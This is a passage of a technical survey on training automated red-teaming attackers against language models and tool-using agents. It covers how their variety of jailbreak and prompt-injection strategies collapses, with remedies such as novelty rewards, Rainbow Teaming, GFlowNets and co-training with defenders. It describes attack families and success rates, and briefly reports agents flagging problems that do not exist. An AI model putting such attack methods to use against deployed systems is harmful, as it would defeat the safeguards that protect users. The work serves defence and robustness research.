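Here d is the average embedding distance between pairs of attacks written for the same request, and each sum covers every request with at least two valid attacks in each set. An ADR of 1 means no change, and 0.75 means the spread fell by a quarter. Tava decided before training that a run would count as narrowed only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75 and the attacker still worked well.

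| Run | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 | First-attempt success, before training and at round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% and 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% and 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% and 77% |

By round 12, the attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread and had become far more successful. Tava measured their success against the untrained target, so the increase doesn't depend on how the target changed during training.

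Diversity didn't fall steadily. In run 1, ADR rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. None of the runs met Tava's criterion at round 4 or round 8, so a developer who checked only early in training could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

The mix of strategies also changed. A program assigned each successful attack to one of seven families. In the first three updates, 53.2% of successful attacks were requests for the harmful content in another format, such as a translation or code, and 14.4% used a hypothetical or fictional framing. In the last three updates, the share of format requests fell to 15.7% and the share of hypothetical or fictional framings rose to 63.2%.

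Part of the measured loss arises because attacks grew to between 1.16 and 2.07 times their original length, and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a loss of roughly 30%. The confidence intervals stay below 1 but extend above 0.75, so the attackers' range clearly narrowed, though by an uncertain amount.

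Tava also decided to end training early, partly because of the budget, after the ADR in all three runs had dropped below the threshold. Stopping at such a point can exaggerate a decline. Finally, the target was learning in every run, so the experiment couldn't show whether the attacker narrowed its attacks because the older ones had stopped working.

### Where the narrowing starts

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) supplied the missing comparison by rerunning the experiment with the target learning as before, with a frozen target, and with half the attacker's learning rate. After 12 attacker updates, ADR was 0.891 with the learning target, 0.496 with the frozen target and 0.995 at half the learning rate. After 24 updates, it was 0.552, 0.519 and 0.705, respectively.

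An attacker can therefore collapse without any change in its target. A learning target seems to delay the collapse, but the timing is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once. The ADRs of the learning-target and frozen-target versions already differed by 0.16 after the first two updates, even though their settings were identical up to that point.

The records of individual attacks fit the formula's explanation. In every update Tava examined, the average distance between successful attacks was 7% to 30% smaller than the average distance between all attacks. Rewarding success therefore favours a tighter cluster from the start. New attacks were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous update had succeeded.

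By the last few updates against the learning target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Late in training, those attacks succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%, so one pattern had almost replaced others that were only ten percentage points less successful. Training may have produced some of this advantage, since an attacker that constantly uses one pattern may get better at it. Tava did not change the reward to test the explanation directly.

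### Choosing a measure of variety

Different measures of attack variety can support opposite conclusions about the same adversary. In Tava's follow-up, a measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed, while the embedding distance fell by almost half in two of the three versions. Counting strategy families can also mislead. In the first study, run 1 ended with 79% of its successes in one family, while run 3's were spread over four, yet both had an ADR of 0.63. Run 3's attacks had become more alike even though they still used several strategies.

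*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to what a developer needs. It tests whether the injection strategies an adversary has found against tool-using agents also explain injections from elsewhere. One language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, a statistical method reduces the descriptions to a small set of recurring components, and another language model grades how well these components explain unseen injections. For RL-Hammer, a reinforcement-learning attacker, this coverage score levelled off early in training, at about 0.20 out of 1 with one agent and 0.35 with another. The attacker kept finding injections that worked, but they added little new. The score depends on the graders' judgement and on a single collection of unseen injections.

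Ordinary faults are easier to count because a program can compare the true record with the altered one and log which field changed, at which call and for how long. A developer can then calculate the effective number of fault types, which is 1 divided by the sum of each type's squared share. In the four-fault example, this number falls from 4 before training to 2.0 at b = 0.1 and 1.0 at b = 0.02.

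### Are prompted adversaries more varied?

A prompted emulator can't collapse during training, but it may have little variety to begin with. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) compared an untrained Qwen3-8B with versions trained to attack chat models, with goals ranging from malware to leaking data. On goals used in its training, the best trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. The untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse on average. Among the trained attackers, however, those that succeeded more often also produced more diverse attacks.

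Training probably removed so little variety because the prompts supplied it. Each prompt included a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request, both written by a much larger model. GRPO compares only outputs written for the same prompt, so it can't make one disguise more common than another as long as the attacker follows its instructions. A program could protect an emulator's variety in the same way by choosing the fault type and writing it into the prompt.

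Padmakumar and colleagues also tried a diversity bonus, which rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from a stored set produced by the untrained model. In one configuration, the bonus made successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's and raised success on unfamiliar goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the bonus, training broke down and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not have the compute to find out why. An attacker could also earn the bonus without varying its attacks, by repeating one that was unlike anything in the stored set.

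Tava's first study gives some reason to doubt that untrained attackers are varied. Before training, 65% of the attacker's successes belonged to one family and 30% to another. After training, the largest family's share was about the same, at 63.2%. But the untrained attacker had only 20 successes across the three runs, 13 of them in the largest family, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. These shares also count only successful attacks. An attacker may try many strategies and succeed with only two, and the untrained attacker was more varied than the trained one by the embedding measure, which includes failed attacks.

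However, the untrained attacker did repeat itself. In the follow-up's frozen-target version, 26% of the attacks it wrote before its first update began with the same four words.

Training can increase variety at first if the starting model produces mostly one type of fault. Suppose a prompted emulator produces 80% timeouts, 10% cut-off records, 5% records of another order and 5% outdated records. Its effective number of fault types is 1.5. With the failure rates from the earlier example and b = 0.1, the best policy produces 6% timeouts, 16% cut-off records, 21% records of another order and 57% outdated records, and the effective number rises to 2.5. At b = 0.02, it falls to 1.0. A training run that moves gradually away from the starting model could therefore become more varied before it narrows, which may be why diversity rose early in two of Tava's runs.

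### Does narrow practice weaken the agent?

The closest evidence comes from He et al., who used RL-Hammer and PISmith, another reinforcement-learning attacker, to collect injections that worked on two agents. They then trained each agent on each collection, either with reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on correct actions, and tested it on 40 tasks from a different benchmark. The table shows the success rate of the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks, so lower is better.

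| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0 | 20.0 |

Agents trained on PISmith's injections were less robust than those trained on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, even though PISmith had broken into more of the training tasks with Qwen3-4B (69% compared with 33%) and had collected more working injections (7,132 compared with 4,282). Each of the 40 test tasks is worth 2.5 points, so three of the differences amount to one or two tasks, and only the 20-point gap in the first row is large.

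The result shows that more successful attacks don't guarantee a more robust agent. It doesn't prove that a lack of variety was the cause, because the collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled their injections. The attacker from He and colleagues, which earns a reward for new strategies, produced the most robust agent in every comparison, but it had also found the most injections.

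The evidence from jailbreaks is weaker still. After Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a chat model against their 14B attacker, the success rate of HarmBench requests fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. The rate for DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had written and shared, fell proportionally less, from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference, but they did not train a second chat model against a more varied attacker.

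For ordinary tool faults, the evidence is that agents react differently to different faults. According to *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that the type of fault determined how an agent failed more than the choice of model did. If recognising an error message and doubting a plausible value are separate skills, an agent that practises only one may not learn the other. Neither study trained agents on faults, so it is still unknown whether practice with outdated records would help an agent notice a record that belongs to another order.

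## What keeps a trained adversary's output varied?

Until someone tests that, training agents on many kinds of fault is safer, so a trained emulator has to keep producing that variety. Nearly all the remedies for collapsing variety come from red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Most of the experiments concern prompts that draw toxic or harmful text from chat models.

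The refund emulator's four faults can serve as a test case for each remedy. The agent fails 60% of the time when given outdated records, 50% with records of another order, 40% with cut-off records and 10% with timeouts. An emulator trained only to maximise reward will produce outdated records almost every time.

### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the adversary for outputs unlike its earlier ones. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added three terms to the usual reward and KL penalty:

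- an entropy bonus for unpredictable text
- a term that falls as a new prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts
- a term that falls as the new prompt's embedding gets closer to those of earlier prompts

The last two terms use a record of everything the adversary has written, so a successful prompt gets less reward each time it recurs. An entropy bonus alone can't do this, because an adversary can get the bonus by choosing at random among a few old prompts.

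With a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 as the adversary, the method drew toxic text from small models at least as often as ordinary reinforcement learning did, using more varied prompts. A heavier KL penalty also increased variety but made the prompts less effective. When Hong and colleagues also rewarded variety in the target's replies, the prompts became less varied, since an old prompt can still draw new replies. Similarly, an emulator rewarded for causing different mistakes could keep returning the same outdated record, which might lead to a double refund in one run and a misleading message to the customer in the next.

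Later tests of the curiosity method were less favourable. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found no successful prompts when they ran the method against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, two chat models with safety training. Hong and colleagues had reported 196 against the same Llama model, but they used a different classifier, and the replies they print as examples are odd rather than toxic. In one, the model denies that college football is a possible activity. A novelty reward pushes the adversary towards unusual text, where a grader is more likely to be wrong. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) counted 4 distinct successful attacks among 1,024 from the curiosity method, and 3 from ordinary PPO.

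Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, found a flaw in the embedding term. It compares each new output with the average of the whole history, which barely changes once the history is long. For example, an emulator might return 1,000 outdated records and then 100 identical records of another order. If the similarity is 0.9 between two outdated records, 1 between two copies of the other order, and 0.2 between the two types, the next copy of the other order has an average similarity to the history of only 0.27, compared with 0.84 for another outdated record. The emulator can therefore keep repeating the copy for a high novelty reward. DiveR-CT instead compares each output with its 16 nearest neighbours, so after 16 copies the similarity is 1 and the novelty reward is at its lowest.

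DiveR-CT also stops paying for ever more harmful replies. Ordinary reinforcement learning prefers an attack that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, although both succeed. Zhao and colleagues set a threshold for the average attack score and maximise

novelty − λ × (threshold − average attack score)

Training raises λ while the average is below the threshold and lowers it, but never below zero, once the average is above the threshold. Against a small version of GPT-2, thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave success rates of 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9%, so the method also controls how hostile the adversary is.

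At a success rate of about 87%, DiveR-CT scored 0.75 on a measure of variety in wording, compared with 0.57 for the curiosity method and 0.04 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Average embedding distance rose only from 0.36 to 0.38, although another measure of variety in meaning rose by 45%. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the target to refuse each method's successful prompts, and training on DiveR-CT's prompts made it the most robust.

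For the refund emulator, a threshold of 0.5 on the agent's average failure rate would allow three kinds of fault, because the agent fails exactly half the time when the emulator returns equal shares of outdated records, records of another order and cut-off records. But the emulator could also reach that average with 83% outdated records and 17% harmless responses that merely look new, so the novelty reward should count only when the agent fails.

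### New wording or new failures?

An adversary can satisfy a novelty reward by rewording the same trick. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used the curiosity method to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo. The method's attacks had a diversity score of 0.08, compared with 0.02 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but they looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". Bullwinkel and colleagues got a similar result with their entropy bonus, and He and colleagues found that attackers trained to plant injections can also meet a diversity requirement by varying the wording of a few strategies.

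Part of the problem is that embedding distance, as a measure of variety, mixes up how an attack works with what it asks for, according to *CoFiBreak* (2026), which concerns jailbreaks over several messages. The same trick applied to two subjects can look like two different attacks. CoFiBreak instead uses a language model to sort attacks into a fixed list of strategies, and rewards the attacker for covering more of them and for varying the content within the same request. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful detailed strategies as the strongest alternative, but its list leaves out any strategy that wasn't identified in advance.

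He and colleagues keep a growing dictionary of the components that recur in the attacker's successful injections, and they give a new injection more reward if the dictionary accounts for it poorly. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one missing strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. They therefore update the dictionary during training, and they keep the old records so that returning to an earlier strategy earns almost no reward.

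The objection is well founded for rewards based on wording or embeddings, but much weaker for rewards based on strategy. Rewards based on wording or embeddings can still be useful, since DiveR-CT's prompts made its target more robust.

Embeddings are an especially poor measure of variety in tool faults. Two outdated records for different customers and products have distant embeddings, even though the fault is the same. A true record and an outdated copy of it differ only in the refund field and a date, so their embeddings are nearly identical. An emulator rewarded for embedding distance could therefore collect the reward by inventing unusual customers. A novelty reward based on the logged type, field, call and duration of each fault avoids this problem.

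### Keeping the best fault in each category

If a developer can name the categories, a program can simply store the best attack in each. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, did this with a grid of ten kinds of harm by ten styles of attack. The method builds on MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later extension, sets out step by step. Each round of Rainbow Teaming works as follows:

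1. A program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. A prompted model rewrites the stored prompt to fit the new cell.
3. The target replies, and a judge model compares that reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt.
4. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply stays in the cell.

This method changes no weights, so it is a prompted adversary with a memory. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked on Llama 2-chat 7B. Rewriting prompts from other cells worked better than writing each from scratch.

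Prompts in different cells can still use the same strategy. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discard rewritten prompts that are too similar to the originals, which removes about 24% of the rewrites. Without this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but word overlap rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because nearly identical prompts filled several cells.

Testing on stored attacks can also make an agent seem to have learned more than it has. After the target was fine-tuned on 12 grids of attacks, the success rate of prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when the researchers ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The fixed categories are also a limit. After Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, their own attacker, which has no grid of fixed categories, still succeeded 83% of the time.

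An archive for the refund emulator could have a row for each of the four faults and a column for each of three calls: the first order lookup, the payment and the lookup that confirms the payment. A program would assign each response to one of the 12 cells by comparing it with the true record, so the emulator couldn't fill two cells with the same fault.

Samvelyan and colleagues also applied the method to trivia, which is closer to tool faults because an answer is right or wrong. They looked for questions that a 7-billion-parameter model got wrong and a 70-billion-parameter model got right, and filled 97% of the grid. A developer could likewise store a fault only if a stronger agent handles it, which would exclude false records that no agent could detect.

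### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, needs no categories because it learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward, rather than to maximise the average reward. With the agent's failure rate as the reward, the four faults would make up 37.5%, 31.3%, 25% and 6.3% of the outputs, and the effective number of fault types would be 3.3.

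Lee and colleagues applied this to red teaming with the loss

(log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

Here π(y) is the probability of output y, R(y) is its reward, and Z, which training has to estimate, is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. The loss is zero when π(y) = R(y)/Z. Training therefore lowers the probability of an output when π(y) is greater than R(y)/Z, even if the output succeeds.

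The reward Lee and colleagues used is more sharply peaked than a plain success rate. It is roughly the harm score raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by a term for how likely the text is under the reference model. This resembles the best policy under a KL penalty, and a small β makes the output collapse again. At β = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, outdated records would make up 85% of the emulator's outputs.

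Lee and colleagues found β hard to set, so they added a second stage. They collected every prompt from training that was harmful and natural enough, then fine-tuned the original model on them, weighting each equally. Against Gemma-2b-it, this raised the success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 98.5% but produced nearly identical prompts, which worked on only one of ten other models. The prompts from the two-stage method worked on all ten, between 23% and 77% of the time.

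A smaller study, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. The two stages raised the attacker's success rate from 8% to 79% and lowered the average similarity between attacks from 0.62 to 0.54, which Ozcam and colleagues still consider high.

Kwon and colleagues traced much of the remaining collapse to the estimate of Z, which is often wrong and makes training unstable. Their Stable-GFlowNet compares two outputs at a time, and Z cancels out:

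(log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂)))²

Suppose the refund emulator returns an outdated record 60% of the time and a record of another order 10% of the time. The outdated record is six times as common, but its reward is only 1.2 times as high. The loss is (log 6 − log 1.2)² ≈ 2.6, and the update makes the outdated record less common relative to the other record.

Two filters support this loss. One ignores pairs whose rewards are almost equal, because the difference may be noise. The other, which replaces the term for the reference model's probability, gives no reward to text whose least likely tokens are too improbable. The table shows results against a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, averaged over three trials of 1,024 attacks. Attacks count as distinct if their embeddings fall into different clusters.

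| Method | Distinct successful attacks | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.0 | 91.7 |
| PPO with curiosity | 4.0 | 36.8 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33.0 | 66.1 |
| Original GFlowNet | 17.7 | 93.8 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134.0 | 92.6 |

Because the count relies on embeddings, some of the 134 may apply the same trick to different subjects. A test of defences is more convincing. When the chat model was fine-tuned on the original GFlowNet's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still worked on it. When it was fine-tuned on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks instead, only 0.03% of the original's worked.

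Dropping the reference model's probability from the reward gave the largest part of this improvement. With the original loss, the attacker found 14 distinct attacks when the reward included that term and 67 when a fluency filter replaced it. Comparing pairs raised the number to 108, and ignoring noisy pairs raised it to 121. With neither the term nor the filter, the attacker wrote gibberish and found nothing. A tool emulator already needs a validity check, which could replace the filter, so a developer may not need to reward the emulator strongly for staying close to the reference model. The check would have to catch impossible records as well as malformed ones.

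### Training against several opponents

Training against many defenders can also keep an attacker's output varied. In early experiments on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they used many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, it learned to probe each for its weakness.

To show this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. But an attack can also fail to transfer because the second model is more robust. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, prompts found for Llama 2-chat worked on Mistral 7B 64% of the time, while prompts found for Mistral worked on Llama 2-chat only 1% of the time. The clearest evidence of different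 strategies would be a pair of defenders where the attacks found for each one fail on the other.

Several opponents may help keep the output varied even if none of them learns, since these nine were frozen. A single learning opponent seems to help less, since in Tava's follow-up it appeared only to delay the narrowing.

A developer can also train a series of attackers instead of one. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically fine-tunes the target on all the attacks found so far, then starts a new GFlowNet attacker. The old attacks now get little reward, and the new attacker starts without the previous one's learned behavior.

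Training against more opponents helps keep an adversary's output varied only if the adversary can tell them apart. Suppose refund agent A usually checks dates and agent B usually checks order numbers. Outdated records make A fail 10% of the time and B 80%, while records of another order make A fail 70% of the time and B 10%. An emulator that can identify the agent does best by giving A records of another order and B outdated ones, for an average failure rate of 75%. An emulator that can't identify the agent gets 45% from outdated records and 40% from records of another order, so training favours returning only outdated ones. GPT-Red can query its opponent before it commits to an attack. A tool emulator would need similar access, or enough of the agent's earlier calls to identify it.

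### Assigning the type of fault

The remaining option is to take the choice of fault away from the trained model. Beutel and colleagues did the equivalent for injections. They prompted GPT-4 Turbo to list goals, such as getting an agent to include a certain link or answer in a certain style, each with a yes-or-no criterion for success. They then trained an attacker to carry out whichever goal it received. They used 4,664 goals with injections in web pages for training and 1,102 other goals with injections in function call results for testing.

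In the multi-step version, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. From the second attempt on, it gets a higher reward the more an attempt differs from the most similar earlier one. The reward multiplies this difference by the attack's success, so an attack must be both new and effective to get a high reward. Long attacks get a lower reward, because otherwise the attacker could make an attack look original by adding irrelevant text.

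The full method measures difference only after removing the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. What remains is closer to the style of the attack. The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Attacker | Success rate (%) | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 2 | 0.78 |
| Trained on assigned goals, one attempt | 32 | 0.56 |
| Trained on five attempts, overall difference rewarded | 42 | 0.50 |
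| Trained on five attempts, style difference rewarded | 35 | 0.62 |

Training made the attacker far more successful but its output less varied. The style reward restored part of the lost variety. Results varied widely between training runs, so the differences among the three trained versions are uncertain.

The same method worked less well for jailbreaks, where half of the success reward came from the assigned goal and half from a general harmfulness score. The attackers mostly pursued the general score, eliciting harmful text 79% to 89% of the time but achieving the assigned goal only 3% to 15% of the time. An emulator told to return a truncated record should therefore earn no reward for returning an outdated one, no matter how badly the agent fails.

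#### A fixed quota for each fault

For the refund agent, a prompted model could read the order tool's specification and list ways the tool could go wrong. Besides the four familiar faults, it might suggest duplicated entries, amounts in the wrong currency, or only the first page of a longer result. The developer would remove the impossible faults, and a program would assign the rest in fixed proportions. The trained emulator would learn how to carry out each fault, including which field to change and at which lookup.

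With the original four faults and 40 groups of eight responses per update, each fault type gets ten groups. If three of the eight cut-off records in one group cause a failure, those three get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. GRPO compares them only with other cut-off records, so the greater success of outdated records doesn't count against them. In a large group with equal numbers of all four faults, outdated records would average +0.41 and timeouts −0.61, and the emulator would drift towards outdated records.

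The next table compares 1,000 faulty lookups under this quota with 1,000 from the collapsed emulator, whose KL penalty has a weight of 0.02. It assumes the failure rates stay the same.

| Fault | Lookups, collapsed | Agent failures | Lookups, quota | Agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated record | 993 | 596 | 250 | 150 |
| Record of another order | 7 | 3 | 250 | 125 |
| Cut-off record | 0 | 0 | 250 | 100 |
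| Timeout | 0 | 0 | 250 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 599 | 1,000 | 400 |

With the quota, the emulator causes a third fewer failures, but 250 of them come from faults other than outdated records, compared with 3 without the quota. Equal shares may not be the best choice. At a failure rate of 10%, about 43% of the timeout groups would contain no failures and the emulator would learn nothing from them, so a developer could give timeouts a smaller quota.

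A quota doesn't prevent the output from narrowing within a type. The emulator might cut off every record at the same field of the first lookup. The developer could set separate quotas for fields and calls, or use the multi-step method, in which the emulator writes several cut-off records in a row and is rewarded for affecting a different field or call each time.

The prompted model's list also limits variety, because the emulator never practises a fault that the list omits. A diversity bonus might uncover others, but the one that Padmakumar and colleagues tried sometimes made training collapse. Leaving one group in ten without an assigned fault type would be more cautious. If the emulator finds a new fault in those groups that passes the validity check and repeatedly makes the agent fail, the developer can add it to the list with its own quota.

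## What happens when adversary and agent are trained against each other?

In most experiments so far, one side stayed fixed while the other learned. Co-training updates the adversary and the agent in the same process, so each keeps changing the problem the other must solve. The adversary can then keep up with an improving agent, but the two can also keep adapting to each other without either improving overall.

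### A game with one spare call

Suppose the refund agent has to send two tool calls before it sees either response. One is the order lookup. The other is a spare call, which the agent can use to retry (send the same lookup again) or cross-check (look up the customer in the payment ledger). The emulator controls the order lookup and makes it either time out or return outdated data.

A retry usually gets past a timeout, but if the record is outdated, a retry only fetches the same record again. The ledger shows yesterday's refund, so checking it reveals that the record is outdated. But the ledger doesn't contain the delivery date and can't replace a missing order. The table shows the agent's success rate in each case.

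| Spare call | Timeout | Outdated data |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cross-check | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If each side always switches to its best response, training goes in a circle:

1. The emulator sends timeouts, and the agent learns to retry. It succeeds 90% of the time.
2. The emulator switches to outdated data, and success falls to 30%.
3. The agent switches to cross-checking, and success rises to 80%.
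4. The emulator goes back to timeouts, and success falls to 40%. The agent then goes back to retrying.

The way out is for both sides to mix their choices. If the agent retries with probability x, its success rate is

0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.5x against timeouts

0.3x + 0.8(1 − x) = 0.8 − 0.5x against outdated data

The two are equal at x = 0.4, so an agent that retries 40% of the time and cross-checks the other 60% succeeds 60% of the time, whatever the emulator does. If the emulator sends timeouts with probability y, retrying succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.6y and cross-checking with probability 0.8 − 0.4y. These are equal at y = 0.5, where the success rate is again 60%. These two mixes form the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own mix.

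Training doesn't necessarily settle there. As long as more than half of the faults are timeouts, each small step of reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to retry, even past 40%.

The agent also loses the habit of retrying. Its success rate on timeouts then drops from 0.9 to 0.4, and it has to relearn the habit when timeouts return.

One side can also overpower the other. If the emulator could return a false record that the agent had no way to detect, it would always do so, and the agent would fail every run. An agent that handled nearly every fault would leave the emulator with almost no failures to learn from.

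Finally, the agent can overfit to the emulator's habits. If the emulator sends timeouts 80% of the time, the agent does best by always retrying, which succeeds 78% of the time. If the real tools then return outdated data in 80% of faulty lookups, that agent succeeds only 42% of the time. The equilibrium agent succeeds 60% of the time in both cases. This makes it safer, but always retrying is better if the developer knows that the real tools mostly time out.

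The cycling depends on the agent choosing how to use its spare call before it sees the first response. If it could see that response first, it would retry after a timeout and cross-check after receiving a record. The emulator would then do best by returning outdated data, and success would stay at 0.8. Cycling is therefore a bigger danger when faults look alike but need different reactions.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, study a game of this kind with jailbreaks. An attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and a defender, the chat model under attack, replies to the new version. They show that with a KL penalty on both sides, the game has exactly one equilibrium. This result assumes an ideal defender that knows whether the original request was harmful. A trained defender has to infer this from the attacker's wording.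 When a harmful request looks harmless, the defender is in the same position as an agent reading an outdated record that looks current.

### Do real attackers and defenders go in circles?

The best test comes from Wallace and colleagues, who trained attackers and defenders together on direct injections in chat messages. They saved both sides at several points and ran the saved attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender. This suggests that training wasn't cycling through the same strategies, since some early attackers would then have done as well as later ones.

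Attack success dipped repeatedly during training as the defender learned to block a strategy, but the attacker then moved on to new ones. More complex strategies appeared only late in training, and the defenders' resistance to unfamiliar attacks rose fairly steadily. This is good evidence against cycling in that setting, though the comparison covers only one kind of task. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' jailbreak experiments, both sides' rewards fluctuated before settling after about 500 steps. Those fluctuations could reflect cycling or real progress on both sides, and the only way to distinguish the two is to compare saved versions.

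Forgetting is harder to judge. A direct test would run a late agent against early adversaries. Wallace and colleagues describe their early attackers as poor in general, so there is little sign that late defenders had become vulnerable to them again, but weak attackers also make this an easy test.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against defenders that didn't learn. These attackers worked mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more likely to repeat one style of attack. The paper mentions this result without giving the data.

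In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreak attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed model used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the model was learning too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6.

The pattern has exceptions. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers only on GPT-4.1, but the attackers also worked on other models. In Tava's experiments, a learning opponent seemed only to delay the narrowing.

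### Practising against old opponents

One protection against forgetting is to keep old opponents in the training mix. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to AlphaStar, which learned to play a real-time strategy game partly by playing against its own past versions.

If the agent in the spare-call game practises equally often against an old emulator that sends timeouts and a newer one that sends outdated data, retrying and cross-checking both succeed 60% of the time, so the agent no longer gains by dropping either. Keeping old opponents in training therefore removes the incentive to switch back and forth between the two habits, but it doesn't by itself lead the agent to the 40/60 mix.

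ARLAS applies this idea to web agents. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, ARLAS trains the agent together with an attacker that plants injections in what the agent reads, and the agent also trains against past versions of the attacker. Their own method, CoER, also trains the attacker against past versions of the agent.

CoER first fine-tunes the attacker on successful attacks written by larger models. It then trains the attacker and the agent with reinforcement learning, each against a mixture of the other's current version and frozen past versions. The agent earns 1 for completing the task without falling for an injection, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The penalty for failing the task discourages the agent from refusing everything.

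Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent and tested it on 1,187 cases in which an attacker could adapt its injections during the run. In the table, safe completion means that the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed.

| Agent | Attack success rate (%) | Safe completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3 | 39.6 |
| Trained on fixed injections | 31.0 | 46.7 |
| Co-trained without past opponents | 28.1 | 52.9 |
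| Co-trained with past opponents | 25.8 | 54.8 |
| The same, after refinement | 0.2 | 76.2 |

Training against past opponents raised safe completion by only about 2 points. A separate comparison, with one training run per version, gave similar results. Safe completion was 51.7% without past opponents, 52.2% and 52.7% with past versions of only one side, and 54.1% with both. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

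For the refinement, Zhang and colleagues ran the saved attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and kept only the runs in which the stronger model stayed safe and finished the task. They then fine-tuned the co-trained agent on 5,760 demonstrations, including some without an injection. Refinement accounts for 25.6 points of the 41-point fall in attack success, and co-training for about 15.5.

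With the teachers, the amount of data and the number of updates held equal, starting from a co-trained agent still helped, and so did using the saved attackers to collect demonstrations. But the method relied on stronger models to show the agent what to do. Every agent was tested against an attacker with the same weights, so the 0.2% doesn't measure how well the agent would resist an attacker trained specifically against it.

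#### Keeping old agents as well

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, deal with forgetting by using old agents alongside the newest one. They had GPT-5.2 write both the environments and the policies as Python programs, for mazes, navigation around obstacles and simulated driving. Each round works as follows:

1. GPT-5.2 writes several candidate policies for the latest environment, and a program keeps the best.
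2. The program tests every stored policy in every stored environment and records the success rates in a table.
3. It calculates the mix of policies with the highest success rate in the worst environment.
4. GPT-5.2 writes several new environments, and the program keeps the one in which this mix does worst.

At the start of each episode, the system draws one stored policy according to the mix. If the stored policies are retrying and cross-checking and the environments are the two faults, step 3 is the same calculation as in the spare-call game and gives the same 40/60 mix.

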